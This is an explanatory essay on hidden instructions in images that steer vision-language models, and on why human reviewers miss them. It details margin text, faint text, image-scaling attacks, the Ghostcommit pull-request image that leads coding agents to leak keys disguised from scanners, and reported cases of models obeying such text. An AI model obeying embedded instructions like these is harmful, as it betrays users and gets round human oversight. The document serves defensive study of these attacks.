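# Hidden instructions in parts of images, and the limits of human review

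## How text in an image becomes an instruction, and who is meant to check

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text or actions. People use these models to describe photographs, extract numbers from scanned forms, draft findings on medical images and operate computers from screenshots. The model reads any text in an image along with the rest of the image, and it can pick up a line in the margin as easily as a headline. If that line is a command, the model sometimes follows it.

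A hidden instruction is content that someone places in an image so that a model acts on it but a human reviewer is likely to miss it. A reviewer is anyone whose check should stop a bad input, from an ordinary user to a professional auditor.

For example, a user might ask a model to summarize a photograph of a street market that an acquaintance sent. The photograph has a line of small text along the top margin with an instruction for the model to do something else. The user wants to know about the market and has no particular reason to look at the margin.

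### From pixels to prompt

The model works from a numerical version of the photograph the user sees. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that reads and writes text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

The service may shrink an image before the encoder processes it. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a limit of 2576 pixels on the long side for recent Claude models, so a 3840 by 2160 image is reduced to 2576 by 1449. OpenAI's guide to image inputs describes a setting for GPT-6 Astra that reduces a 2048 by 2048 image to 1600 by 1600, although the default keeps nearly all images at full size and rejects the very largest. Shrinking can make small text disappear. It can also change what an image appears to contain, so the reviewer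 and the model may end up with different pictures.

The encoder then works on small squares called patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, could classify images very well from a plain sequence of patches. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels and OpenAI's 32 by 32. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adjusts each vector using the others. A final conversion then gives the vectors the length that the language model uses for text. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, sit in the same sequence as the text tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the typed request.

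*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into visual tokens. The model divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. It then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and the resulting 256 tokens go into the prompt. Each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. Google's Gemini models use more tokens, about 1,120 per image by default, according to Google's *Media resolution* page.

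Some models first cut a large picture into tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with tiles of, for instance, 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder processes each tile separately and typically produces 256 tokens from it, and the tokens from all the tiles then form one sequence. So the tile that holds the corner of the market photograph gets as many tokens as the tile that holds the stalls, and the encoder processes it without any information about the stalls.

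From there the language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution:

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v₁, …, vₘ)

Here the t's are text tokens (the typed request, then the answer so far) and the v's are the visual tokens. Nothing in this expression separates what the user wants from what merely appears in the image. Developers train models to respect the difference, which makes them tend to do so but adds no barrier to the mechanism itself.

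### Why a small corner can outweigh the main subject

Claude represents a 1000 by 1000 photograph as 1,296 visual tokens, in a grid of 36 by 36. A strip one patch deep along the top margin takes up 36 of them. That is under 3% of the image, but it can be more tokens than the typed request, which may be about a dozen tokens long.

The area of a region determines how many tokens it gets, but attention, the calculation a transformer uses to weight tokens, has no term for area. It weights every available token by its relevance to the token being written. Several hundred patches of awning may therefore contribute very little to the next word of the answer, while one legible sentence is directly relevant to it.

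Some models often follow commands printed on a photograph. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed short commands on photographs and counted an attack as successful only when the model's answer exactly matched the attacker's chosen word. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across four positions in the image, and in 52% at the smallest of four text sizes. For LLaVA-1.6-72B, the success rate ranged from 35% to 69% by position and fell to 2% at the smallest size. Attacks on many smaller models hardly ever succeeded.

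False text can also override what a model sees in the scene. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 6,057 video samples, some with on-screen text that contradicted the events shown, and found that models systematically followed the text. The overlays appeared on every frame and made claims about the scene, so the result is evidence about the influence of written words in general and weaker evidence about commands in a margin.

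Models can pick up small text at the margins of an image, but they don't always. *MSTAR* (2025) reports that BLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, found the prominent words in an image but missed a smaller phrase until the researchers covered the prominent ones. Text can also be too small for a model to read reliably. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well seven current models read printed codes. On a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read capital letters 6 pixels tall or smaller at least half the time. On a canvas of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, which most of the services shrink, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels tall. A thick red ring marked each code, so the test didn't measure whether the models could find text in a busy scene.

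### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in material it was only meant to read. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the model's prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in outside material, such as a web page or an email, that the model later processes for someone else. The market photograph is an indirect injection because the user is innocent and the attacker takes no part in the conversation.

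Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and traced it to a blurred line between data and instructions. Ordinary software keeps the two apart, at least in principle, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. They compared letting a model process untrusted material to running a stranger's program. They also found that a chatbot built into a web browser would act on text that was invisible to the user on the page they were reading.

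Attackers can also send commands to a model through a picture, which *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) calls visual prompt injection. They don't need to handle an image file. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a camera can deliver words printed on a nearby object to the model, so the attacker doesn't need access to the text interface either.

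### The early history, 2021 to 2024

The models in this part of the story are all out of date, and their success rates describe the past.

Text in images could cause models to mislabel pictures before models could follow instructions in images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that sorts pictures into categories. CLIP had learned to recognize written words, and those words could override what the picture showed. In the best-known example, reported by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and remarked that they needed no technology beyond pen and paper. Because CLIP could only label images, the attacks could do no more than produce a wrong label.

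Greshake and colleagues had already constructed an example of a prompt hidden in an image for their 2023 paper. In October of that year, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected the first public cases against GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. In one, plain text in a picture replaced the user's request with the attacker's. In another, a cartoon carried instructions that led the model to send a summary of the user's private conversation to an outside server. The third image looked like a blank white square but contained off-white instructions, which GPT-4V read and followed. Willison saw no easy fix, since a model is useful precisely because it follows the instructions people give it.

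These demonstrations do not show how often such attacks succeed. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, using a set-up very close to the market photograph. They added a white margin above each of 500 images and wrote in it a command to drop the user's task and do a different one. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did the new task alone and got it right. GPT-4V switched tasks in 17.0% of cases and answered correctly in about 93% of those, for an attack success rate of 15.8%. The rate was 6.6% for Google's Gemini and below 2% for three other models.

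Kimura and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often on models that were better at reading text in images, with a correlation of 0.861. That correlation is based on only five models, and Cheng and colleagues later found that several small models could report the embedded command accurately but did not follow it. The ability to read the text seems to be necessary for this kind of attack, but not sufficient. Telling the model to disregard instructions in the image had mixed results. It cut the success rate on GPT-4V to 1.8% in the tests by Kimura and colleagues, but a similar line in the tests by Cheng and colleagues reduced the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 67% to 50% for one target word.

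### What changes when the model can act

If the model in the example can only write, the worst outcome is a false or useless summary, which the user may well spot. An agent is a model that can also use tools, for example to send messages, edit files, buy things or run code. The same line in the margin can then cause an action, which may be finished before anyone reads the model's output. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a compromised model with access to other systems would give attackers a way into them.

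*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that were answering ordinary questions about document images. The models had a tool available, to be used only if the user's request required it. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right details. Commands written in plain language succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An adaptive attack, which revises its attempts based on the model's responses, succeeded 47%, 47% and 85% of the time on the same models. When the goal was to leak private details that the model had been told to protect, the adaptive attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on all three.

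The low figures for plain commands are encouraging. Chen and colleagues suggest that current models may treat text in an image as part of the document rather than as an order. The high figures show that persistent attacks can overcome this tendency. All three models now have successors, and the adaptive attacker could usually query the target many times, which not every real attacker can do. But attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked against GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases with no further tuning.

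### The people who are meant to catch it

Vendors rely on human checking. Anthropic tells customers not to use Claude for sensitive image analysis without human oversight, and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn against relying on their models to interpret CT scans. This advice assumes that someone looks at the image, or at least at the result, but what that person typically sees depends on the job.

| Reviewer | What is in front of them | What they are looking for |
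|---|---|---|
| User | A preview of the image in a chat window, then the model's answer | An answer that fits the request |
| Clinician | A scan or slide, and the model's draft finding | Signs of disease |
| Code reviewer | Changed lines of code; an image file perhaps only as a name or thumbnail | Bugs and unsafe changes |
| Person watching an agent | Passing screenshots, a log of actions, requests for approval | An action that looks wrong |
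| Auditor | Stored records, often a sample, after the event | The cause of a failure, or a pattern of failures |

None of them is responsible for checking the margins of images. The clinician may study an image more closely than anyone else on the list, but is looking for tumours. The person watching an agent relies on noticing something odd, and an attacker can make sure there is little to notice. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on a simulated chat-channel agent and counted one as successful only if the agent produced nothing besides the malicious tool call, so that no stray message would alert a human. An image combined with a text message met that standard in 90% of attempts on GPT-5.5. They add that an attacker could delete the messages afterwards, which would leave the auditor with almost no trace.

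### Four conditions for a catch

For a reviewer to stop the line in the market photograph by looking at the image, four things have to be true.

1. The content is shown. The picture on the reviewer's screen must contain the line. A preview that crops the margin removes it before the reviewer has any chance.
2. It can be seen. At that size, contrast and viewing distance, human eyes must be able to make the line out. Off-white text on white may fail here even for someone staring straight at it.
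3. It is noticed. The reviewer's attention must actually land on the line. Someone absorbed in the stalls can overlook perfectly legible words at the edge.
4. It is recognised as an instruction. The reviewer must understand that the line addresses the model. A person may take it for a caption or a watermark, and some content that steers a model does not look like language at all.

The instruction gets through if any of the four conditions fails, so the chance of catching it is at most the chance of meeting the least likely condition. The remedies also differ. A sharper monitor makes faint text easier to see but can't restore a cropped margin, and a warning to search the edges doesn't help a reviewer who finds the text but mistakes it for a caption.

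## When the reviewer and the model are shown different images

If the line in the market photograph never reaches the reviewer's screen, a careful reviewer does no better than a careless one.

A hidden instruction can stay off the reviewer's screen through transformation or omission. In transformation, software resizes or otherwise processes the image, and the picture that the model receives (the model's view) contains something that the picture on the reviewer's screen (the presented view) does not. In omission, the model receives a file, or part of a file, that nobody shows the reviewer. Omission takes very little technical skill to exploit, while transformation usually takes some, and omission looks like the bigger problem for people who review code.

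### How shrinking changes a picture

To shrink an image, software computes a smaller grid of pixels from a larger one. This is resampling, and a row of 12 pixels is enough to show how it can go wrong. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Every pixel in the row has the light value 200 except the 1st, 5th and 9th, which have the dark value 40:

40, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200

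Suppose the software has to reduce this row to three pixels. The result depends heavily on how it does so.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep every fourth pixel, starting with the 1st | 40, 40, 40 |
| Keep every fourth pixel, starting with the 2nd | 200, 200, 200 |
| Average each group of four | 160, 160, 160 |

The original row is three-quarters light, yet the first method makes it uniformly dark. Starting one pixel later removes the dark pixels. Averaging represents the row most accurately, because its result, (40 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 160, is the average brightness of the whole row.

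The false dark row is an example of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart show a pattern that the original doesn't have. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, recording a repeating pattern faithfully requires more than two samples per cycle of its finest detail. The dark pixels here recur every four pixels, but the software samples only one pixel in every four, so its samples are identical to those from a solid dark row.

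In a full image the loss is greater, because the software skips pixels in both directions. If it keeps every fourth pixel across and down, it keeps one in sixteen. Whoever controls those pixels controls the entire small picture, while the other fifteen-sixteenths of the full image can still show a market.

Real software is often less crude than this. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes three common methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single original pixel, as in the first two rows of the table. Bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest pixels. Bicubic interpolation blends sixteen and gives some of them much more weight than others. In their basic form, these methods use the same number of pixels however much the image shrinks. If the image shrinks to an eighth of its width and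 height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, but the bilinear method uses only 4 of them and the bicubic method 16. Only some software widens the blend to cover all 64, a precaution known as anti-aliasing. The same file can therefore produce different small images in different products.

### From wrong labels to hidden commands

Researchers first exploited this weakness against systems that sort pictures into categories. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) described images that looked like one thing at full size and another after scaling. The attack caused obvious misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services did not reveal how they scaled images or to what size.

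Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory behind such attacks in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. They pointed out that the attacks do not depend on the learning algorithm. Training a better model doesn't help, because the attacks take effect before the model receives the picture. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, makes the same point in *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, a summary from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, and adds that the team found a few scaling algorithms that withstand the attack. Quiring and colleagues also presented a defence that they say prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against both ordinary and adaptive attacks.

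However, a defence only helps in the products that adopt it, and five years later Trail of Bits found the weakness in a range of commercial AI products. The consequences were worse by then because the small picture could contain a written command instead of a misleading object, and the model receiving it could use tools.

Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed a command when an AI product shrank them. The attack worked on Google Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and programming interface, on Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers), on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI product from another company.

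The command-line tool gave users no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed them the full-size image, not the version the model received. This is arguably worse than showing nothing, because a careful user would have checked the wrong image and felt reassured.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the model sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. It used Zapier, a service that connects AI models to other applications. The default Zapier configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. If the tool had asked for confirmation before sending the data, the user might have refused, even without seeing the scaled-down image that revealed the command.

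Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible in each product but give little evidence of how reliable it was. The attack also took preparation, because the team had to identify each product's resampling method from the outside and adapt the image to it. Reviewers need to know the method too, because they can't reproduce the image the model receives from its final dimensions alone, which are what vendors' guides may state, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do.

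### How far the threat reaches

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues provide the numbers that the demonstrations lack. They used an image generator to work short phrases into busy scenes, such as woven baskets and dense forest. They paired 30 phrases with 10 scenes and finalized the resulting 300 test images before querying any target model.

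The researchers showed each model an image at 512 by 512 pixels and, separately, a much smaller version. Each time, they asked it to describe the image and report any text it could see. Another model compared the answers with the hidden phrase. An attempt succeeded only if the tested model reported the phrase from the smaller image but not from the 512-pixel one.

At 64 by 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 60.33% of cases on GPT-4o, 57.67% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% on Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% on Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers tested the same images at three larger sizes, the average success rate fell steeply.

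| Size the model received | Reduction in width | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

Models differed most at 128 pixels, where the rate was 30.7% for Claude and 7.0% for Gemini. At the two largest sizes, no model exceeded 10.7%.

These images don't rely on the aliasing in the 12-pixel row. Their letter shapes have to survive averaging, and a different row shows how that can happen:

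240, 80, 240, 80, 200, 40, 200, 40

At full size, the most obvious feature of this row is the large jump between neighbouring pixels. Averaging in fours, which prevented a false pattern in the first row, removes these jumps and leaves two pixels, 160 and 120. The faint pattern that is now visible was present in the original, where the right half was already slightly darker than the left.

A separate test fits this explanation. On 100 images and one open model, Zhao and colleagues tried area resampling, which averages blocks of pixels, as a defence. The attack's success rate fell only from 68% to 67%. A product that adopts a scaling method resistant to aliasing may therefore still be vulnerable to these images. The researchers' own detector, ScaleGuard, worked better. It looks for text that appears only in the smaller versions of an image.

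In the 58.75% figure, "success" means that a model reported some words when asked directly what words it could see, not that it obeyed them. The study also did not test whether people could see the phrases at full size, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the phrases are imperceptible to humans. A person who squinted at one of the images, or saw it from across a room, might well make out the letters, because squinting and distance both blur fine texture much as shrinking does. For that person, the presented view would contain the phrase, and the attack would work only if the reviewer failed to see or notice it.

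The reduction from 512 to 64 pixels is also far larger than those in the vendors' guides. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a stress test and don't assume that deployed models work at that resolution. An image 64 pixels wide would span little more than two of Claude's 28-pixel patches. Claude's service reduces the width of a 3840-pixel image by a factor of about 1.5, which is close to the last row of the table.

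That comparison somewhat understates the risk. The researchers tuned their images for 64 pixels and reused them unchanged at the larger sizes, so the low rates apply only to those images. An attacker who tuned images for 336 pixels might do better. Attackers can also choose how large a file to send. An image 8,000 pixels wide has to shrink by a factor of about three to fit Claude's limit, which puts it between the second and third rows. The Trail of Bits attacks worked at whatever sizes the products used in 2025. Still, the danger clearly grows with the amount of shrinking. Trail of Bits expects it to be greater on phones and other small devices, where software more often forces images to a fixed size.

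Even when a model recovers the hidden words, it rarely acts on them. Zhao and colleagues placed their images on a web page beside ordinary buttons and ten elements under the attacker's control, and had two agents complete a task there. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden phrase in 67.67% of runs, and the one based on GPT-4o did so in 30.33%. The agents took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% and 3.67% of runs, respectively, compared with 2.33% and 1.67% in the baseline runs. If each rate covers the 300 test images, the increase is five runs for the Gemini agent and six for the GPT-4o agent, which could be chance.

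The set-up also favoured the attack, because the task told the agents to look for hidden text in the image and identify it, which no ordinary user would do. But the page displayed the image at its full 512 pixels, so the experiment didn't force the heavy shrinking that made the phrases easiest to recover. The 4% figure is weak evidence of a danger to agents under these conditions, and it doesn't show what would happen in a product that shrinks its screenshots heavily.

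### When the reviewer gets the smaller picture

Shrinking can also hide text from the reviewer without a specially made image. Suppose the market photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the line along the top is in letters 12 pixels tall. The chat window displays a preview 400 pixels wide, in which the letters are 1.2 pixels tall, too small to read even if the reviewer enlarges the preview. The model's copy is 2,576 pixels wide, so its letters are nearly 8 pixels tall, a size that the models Vohra and Xu tested could often read on a small canvas.

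This is ordinary small print, and using it requires no knowledge of resampling methods. If the user opens the full-size file, the line is visible again, though they may still miss it. Many users won't open it, because they got the picture from an acquaintance and only want a summary. Anyone who judges the photograph by its preview has in effect reviewed a different file from the one the model receives.

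### Files that nobody opens

In an omission attack, the reviewer doesn't look at even a poor copy of the image. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group, at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, disclosed an attack of this kind on 11 July 2026 and named it Ghostcommit. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes how it works. The attack begins with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that others can review before it joins the main code.

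The pull request adds an image that contains instructions, along with a text file of project conventions that refers coding agents to the image. Human reviewers see the image listed as a binary file among the changed lines of text and typically don't open it. AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit also skip images by default, so the change goes through.

Later, a developer asks a coding agent to do a routine task. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code, disguised so that automatic scanners for leaked secrets don't recognise them. When the new code becomes public, the attacker can recover the passwords and keys.

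The delay makes this attack hard to catch. The people who could have rejected the image finished their work before any agent opened it, and the developer who triggers the attack may never have seen the original pull request. The researchers say "Nobody looks at images," and because the attack relies on reviewers not opening the file, the text doesn't need to be small or faint.

Models that opened the image did not always obey its instructions. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the instructions and recorded the secrets when it ran inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. Inside Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same material and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried there. Malwarebytes concludes that the software around a model, which controls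 what files are loaded and what conventions are trusted, mattered more than the choice of model. The human reviewers did not see the instructions in any of these cases, so they played no part in the refusals.

The ASSET researchers also studied how much review code changes get, examining 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). NSFOCUS reports that 73% of the pull requests merged into the projects' main code had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

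If that figure is typical, the unopened image is often a secondary problem, because nobody has examined the rest of the change either. But the figure doesn't measure the chance that a malicious pull request would get through. Maintainers may approve a colleague's routine update with little scrutiny and look much harder at a stranger's first contribution, and an attacker will often be a stranger. The sample also consists of very active public projects, so it is weak evidence about private code at a bank or hospital. Even a substantive review can miss the image, since a reviewer might read every changed line and leave a thoughtful comment on the code without opening the image file.

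### How often attackers use the gap

Ghostcommit is a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often real attackers rely on omission. The best evidence on that comes from hidden text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. An issue is a bug report or request that anyone with an account can usually file. The underlying text of a post can include hidden comments, which GitHub never displays on the page but many AI agents receive.

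In one case from July 2026, maintainers (the people who run a project) saw what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool. The underlying text also contained a hidden message that tried to make the project's own AI agent expose an access token. The message wasn't visible in the displayed report, so a maintainer couldn't have found it by reading that version more carefully.

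Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in the whole collection, about one in 3.3 million items. But more than half targeted a particular agent that the project used to sort issues, review code or run automated tests, and 19 were in repositories owned by large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average rate across GitHub therefore understates the risk to a prominent project that lets an agent read whatever strangers submit.

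The search did not cover images, so it would not have found the Ghostcommit image, and its figure of one in 3.3 million can't be used as the rate of hidden instructions in pictures. The figure does suggest that, as of late 2026, attackers were not exploiting even the easy text version of this gap on a large scale.

Showing people everything the agent receives would give them a lot of harmless text to read. About 4.9 million of the items contained hidden text, even after the researchers had filtered out routine markers from automated tools. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors. A maintainer who read all of it would go through roughly 114,000 items for each attack. Some projects also hide text so that their own agents can leave each other messages. That use made up two-thirds of the hidden text directed at AI, and it grew fivefold in four months, so a site can't treat all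 hidden text as hostile.

The alternative is to remove the hidden comments before the agent reads the document. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed the comments first, no model carried out any. The agent then sees the same document as the maintainer, and the maintainer doesn't have to do anything.

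With images this is harder, because software has no simple way to tell which parts of a picture a reviewer would have overlooked. But it can avoid creating a second version of the picture. Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Astra already comes close to this. When a product must change an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives, even in a command-line tool. Auditors need that version too, because if a company keeps only the original upload, an auditor who opens it after an incident will see the same harmless picture that the user saw.

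## Text too small or too faint: human limits and model limits compared

Even when the chat window shows the whole market photograph, including the margin, the reviewer can't read the line of text there if the letters are too small or too faint for human eyes.

People and models have similar limits on how small text can be before they can't read it, as long as both see the image at full size. The comparison is less clear for faint text. Some models obey text that looks very faint to people, while others stop obeying as it fades. Researchers who describe their text as invisible have rarely tested whether people can see it.

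### How large a letter has to be

Whether someone can make out a letter depends on its visual angle, which is its size at the eye. For small objects,

angle in arcminutes ≈ 3,438 × height ÷ distance

where 3,438 is the number of arcminutes in a radian. A typical desktop monitor has pixels about 0.25 mm wide. From 60 cm away, one pixel spans 3,438 × 0.25 ÷ 600, or about 1.4 arcminutes.

Visual acuity is the finest detail a person can make out at high contrast. On eye charts, normal acuity means recognising a letter 5 arcminutes tall. *Font effects on reading parameters* describes a reading-chart standard that applies the same measure to lowercase letters such as "o" and "x". The 30 people tested in *Visual requirement for Chinese reading with normal vision* needed slightly larger text on average, at 6.1 arcminutes for English letters and 7.1 for Chinese characters.

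Take the 12-pixel letters in the 4,000-pixel-wide photograph again, this time with a chat window that shrinks the picture to 1,000 pixels.

| What the reviewer does | Letter height on screen | Visual angle |
|---|---|---|
| Views part of the picture at full size from 60 cm | 12 pixels | 17.2 arcminutes |
| Views the shrunken picture from 60 cm | 3 pixels | 4.3 arcminutes |
| Views the shrunken picture from 30 cm | 3 pixels | 8.6 arcminutes |

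At full size, the letters are nearly three times the height that the average person in that study needed to read them. In the shrunken picture, they are smaller than the 5-arcminute letter, and most people can't read them.

Leaning in raises the text's visual angle above the limit again, but it doesn't restore the detail that shrinking removed. *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* cites an earlier experiment on reading speed in which letters 15 arcminutes tall needed about 6.6 samples (roughly, pixels) from top to bottom. A letter 3 pixels tall has fewer than half that many. At that size, an "e", an "o" and a "c" may look like the same grey blob at any distance, so the reviewer has to open the original file.

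Reading fluently also requires larger text than recognising letters one at a time. Participants in the Chinese reading study needed characters of 24.2 arcminutes, more than three times their threshold, to reach full speed. A 12-pixel character is therefore large enough to recognise but too small to read quickly, at least in Chinese.

These numbers depend on the reviewer and the device. *How to design font size for older adults* points out that people's distance from a screen varies, and that eyesight and lighting also affect what they can read. Phones have much smaller pixels. If a phone with 0.055 mm pixels displays the original file pixel for pixel, a 12-pixel letter spans under 8 arcminutes at 30 cm, which is only just legible for many people.

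### Reading away from the point of gaze

So far I have assumed nothing about where the reviewer is looking, but these limits only apply at the centre of gaze.

 

Standard tests of detail vision cover less than 1 degree around that centre, according to *Possible limits of calibrating reading charts with the Landolt ring*. On the monitor described above, 1 degree is about 42 pixels. A circle with that radius covers less than 1% of a picture displayed at 1,000 by 750 pixels. The reviewer sees everything else less sharply until they move their eyes.

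A common approximation is that the smallest legible letter doubles in size about 2 degrees from the point of gaze and grows by the same amount every 2 degrees after that. Someone looking at the middle of this picture is about 9 degrees from the top margin. A letter there would have to be about 5 × (1 + 9/2) = 27 arcminutes tall to be legible, so even a black 12-pixel letter on white, at 17 arcminutes, is too small.

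Crowding makes this worse, because a person may recognise a letter on its own but not when other letters are close to it. *Learning to Identify Near-Acuity Letters, either with or without Flankers*, a study of adults with amblyopia (lazy eye), measured the effect by showing three letters in a row and asking participants to identify the middle one. The researchers varied the spacing from 0.8 to 3 times the letter height and found the spacing at which people got about half the letters right.

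Crowding is usually slight at the centre of gaze but strong away from it. As a rule of thumb, neighbouring letters interfere with each other if they are closer together than half their distance from the point of gaze. For text 9 degrees away, that spacing is 4.5 degrees, enough to fit a dozen or more of the letters in the margin. The reviewer may notice that something is there, but it will look like texture until they look straight at it, and whether they do depends on their attention.

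### How faint a letter can be

Contrast is the difference in luminance between the text and its background, divided by the background's luminance. *Claimed Effects, Outcome Variables and Methods of Measurement for Health Claims* calls this the Weber formula and recommends it for constant backgrounds, such as a white page.

Consider near-white letters, with a pixel value of 250, on a white background of 255. The pixel values differ by 2%, but the light from a screen isn't proportional to the pixel value. It rises roughly as the value to the power of 2.2:

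(250 ÷ 255)^2.2 ≈ 0.957

The letters emit 95.7% as much light as the page, so their contrast is about 4%.

A person's contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which they can do a task, such as naming a letter, and their contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity changes with the fineness of detail. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, call it the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. The curve is an upside-down U, as *Contrast Sensitivity Impairment in Diabetic Retinopathy* explains. People are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness and less sensitive to very fine or very broad ones.

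On the Pelli–Robson chart, a common clinical test with large letters that get steadily fainter, healthy adults can typically read letters down to a contrast of 1% to 2%. Near-white text has two to four times that contrast, which makes a big difference. *Quantification of Expected Information Gain in Visual Acuity and Contrast Sensitivity Tests* gives a formula for the chance that someone names a letter correctly:

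p = g + (1 − g − λ/2) × (1 − e^(−(c × S)^b))

Here c is the contrast and S is the person's sensitivity. For this chart, g is 0.1, the chance of guessing one of ten letters correctly, and λ is 0.04, an allowance for careless errors. The steepness of the curve, b, is 4.05. At half the threshold contrast, the person names about 15% of letters correctly, barely better than guessing. At the threshold they get about 66% right, and at twice the threshold about 98%. A healthy reviewer who looks straight at a large near-white headline should therefore be able to read it.

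Smaller letters need more contrast. *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* explains this with two laws. Under Ricco's law, which applies to small targets, the contrast needed is inversely proportional to the target's area, so a letter half as tall needs four times the contrast. Under Piper's law, which applies to larger targets, a letter half as tall needs about twice the contrast.

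The letters on the chart are about ten times as tall as a 12-pixel letter on a monitor. Neither law holds across that whole range, so we can't calculate an exact threshold for the smaller letter from the chart. Many laboratory studies also use larger letters. The smallest in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* (Hall, Wang and colleagues, 2014) were about 40 arcminutes tall. But if a threshold of 2% slightly more than doubles, 4% text becomes hard to read. A near-white line of text in 12-pixel letters is probably close to the limit for a healthy reader and beyond it for many others.

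Glare lowers the contrast further. A reflection that adds as much light as the white page emits doubles the brightness of the background but leaves the difference between text and page the same, so the contrast drops from 4% to 2%. A monitor with its contrast set too high may display pixel values of 250 and 255 as the same white, while a photo editor can increase the difference until the text is obvious.

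On a dark background, the visibility of faint text depends on the lighting in the room. Text with a pixel value of 5 on black adds only about 0.15% of the light of a white pixel. If reflections and leaked light amount to 1% of white, the text has a contrast of 15%. In a bright room where they amount to 5%, the contrast is only 3%. The same text could therefore be fairly easy to see in the evening but very hard to see at noon.

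### Invisible or merely inconspicuous

Text is invisible to a reviewer if they can't make it out on their screen even when told exactly where to look. It is inconspicuous if they can make it out but probably won't notice it unprompted. In a middle case, a person can see a faint grey band but can't read the words in it.

A warning to check the margins can help only with inconspicuous text, which reviewers can see but may overlook. Studies of hidden instructions often use words such as "imperceptible" both for this text and for text that people cannot see, but a few calculations suggest that much of the text in these studies was only inconspicuous.

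### Models also struggle with tiny text

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) provide the clearest data on text size in *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests in black text on white images, told four models to follow the instructions in the image, and counted how often they complied. One of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the other three date from 2025.

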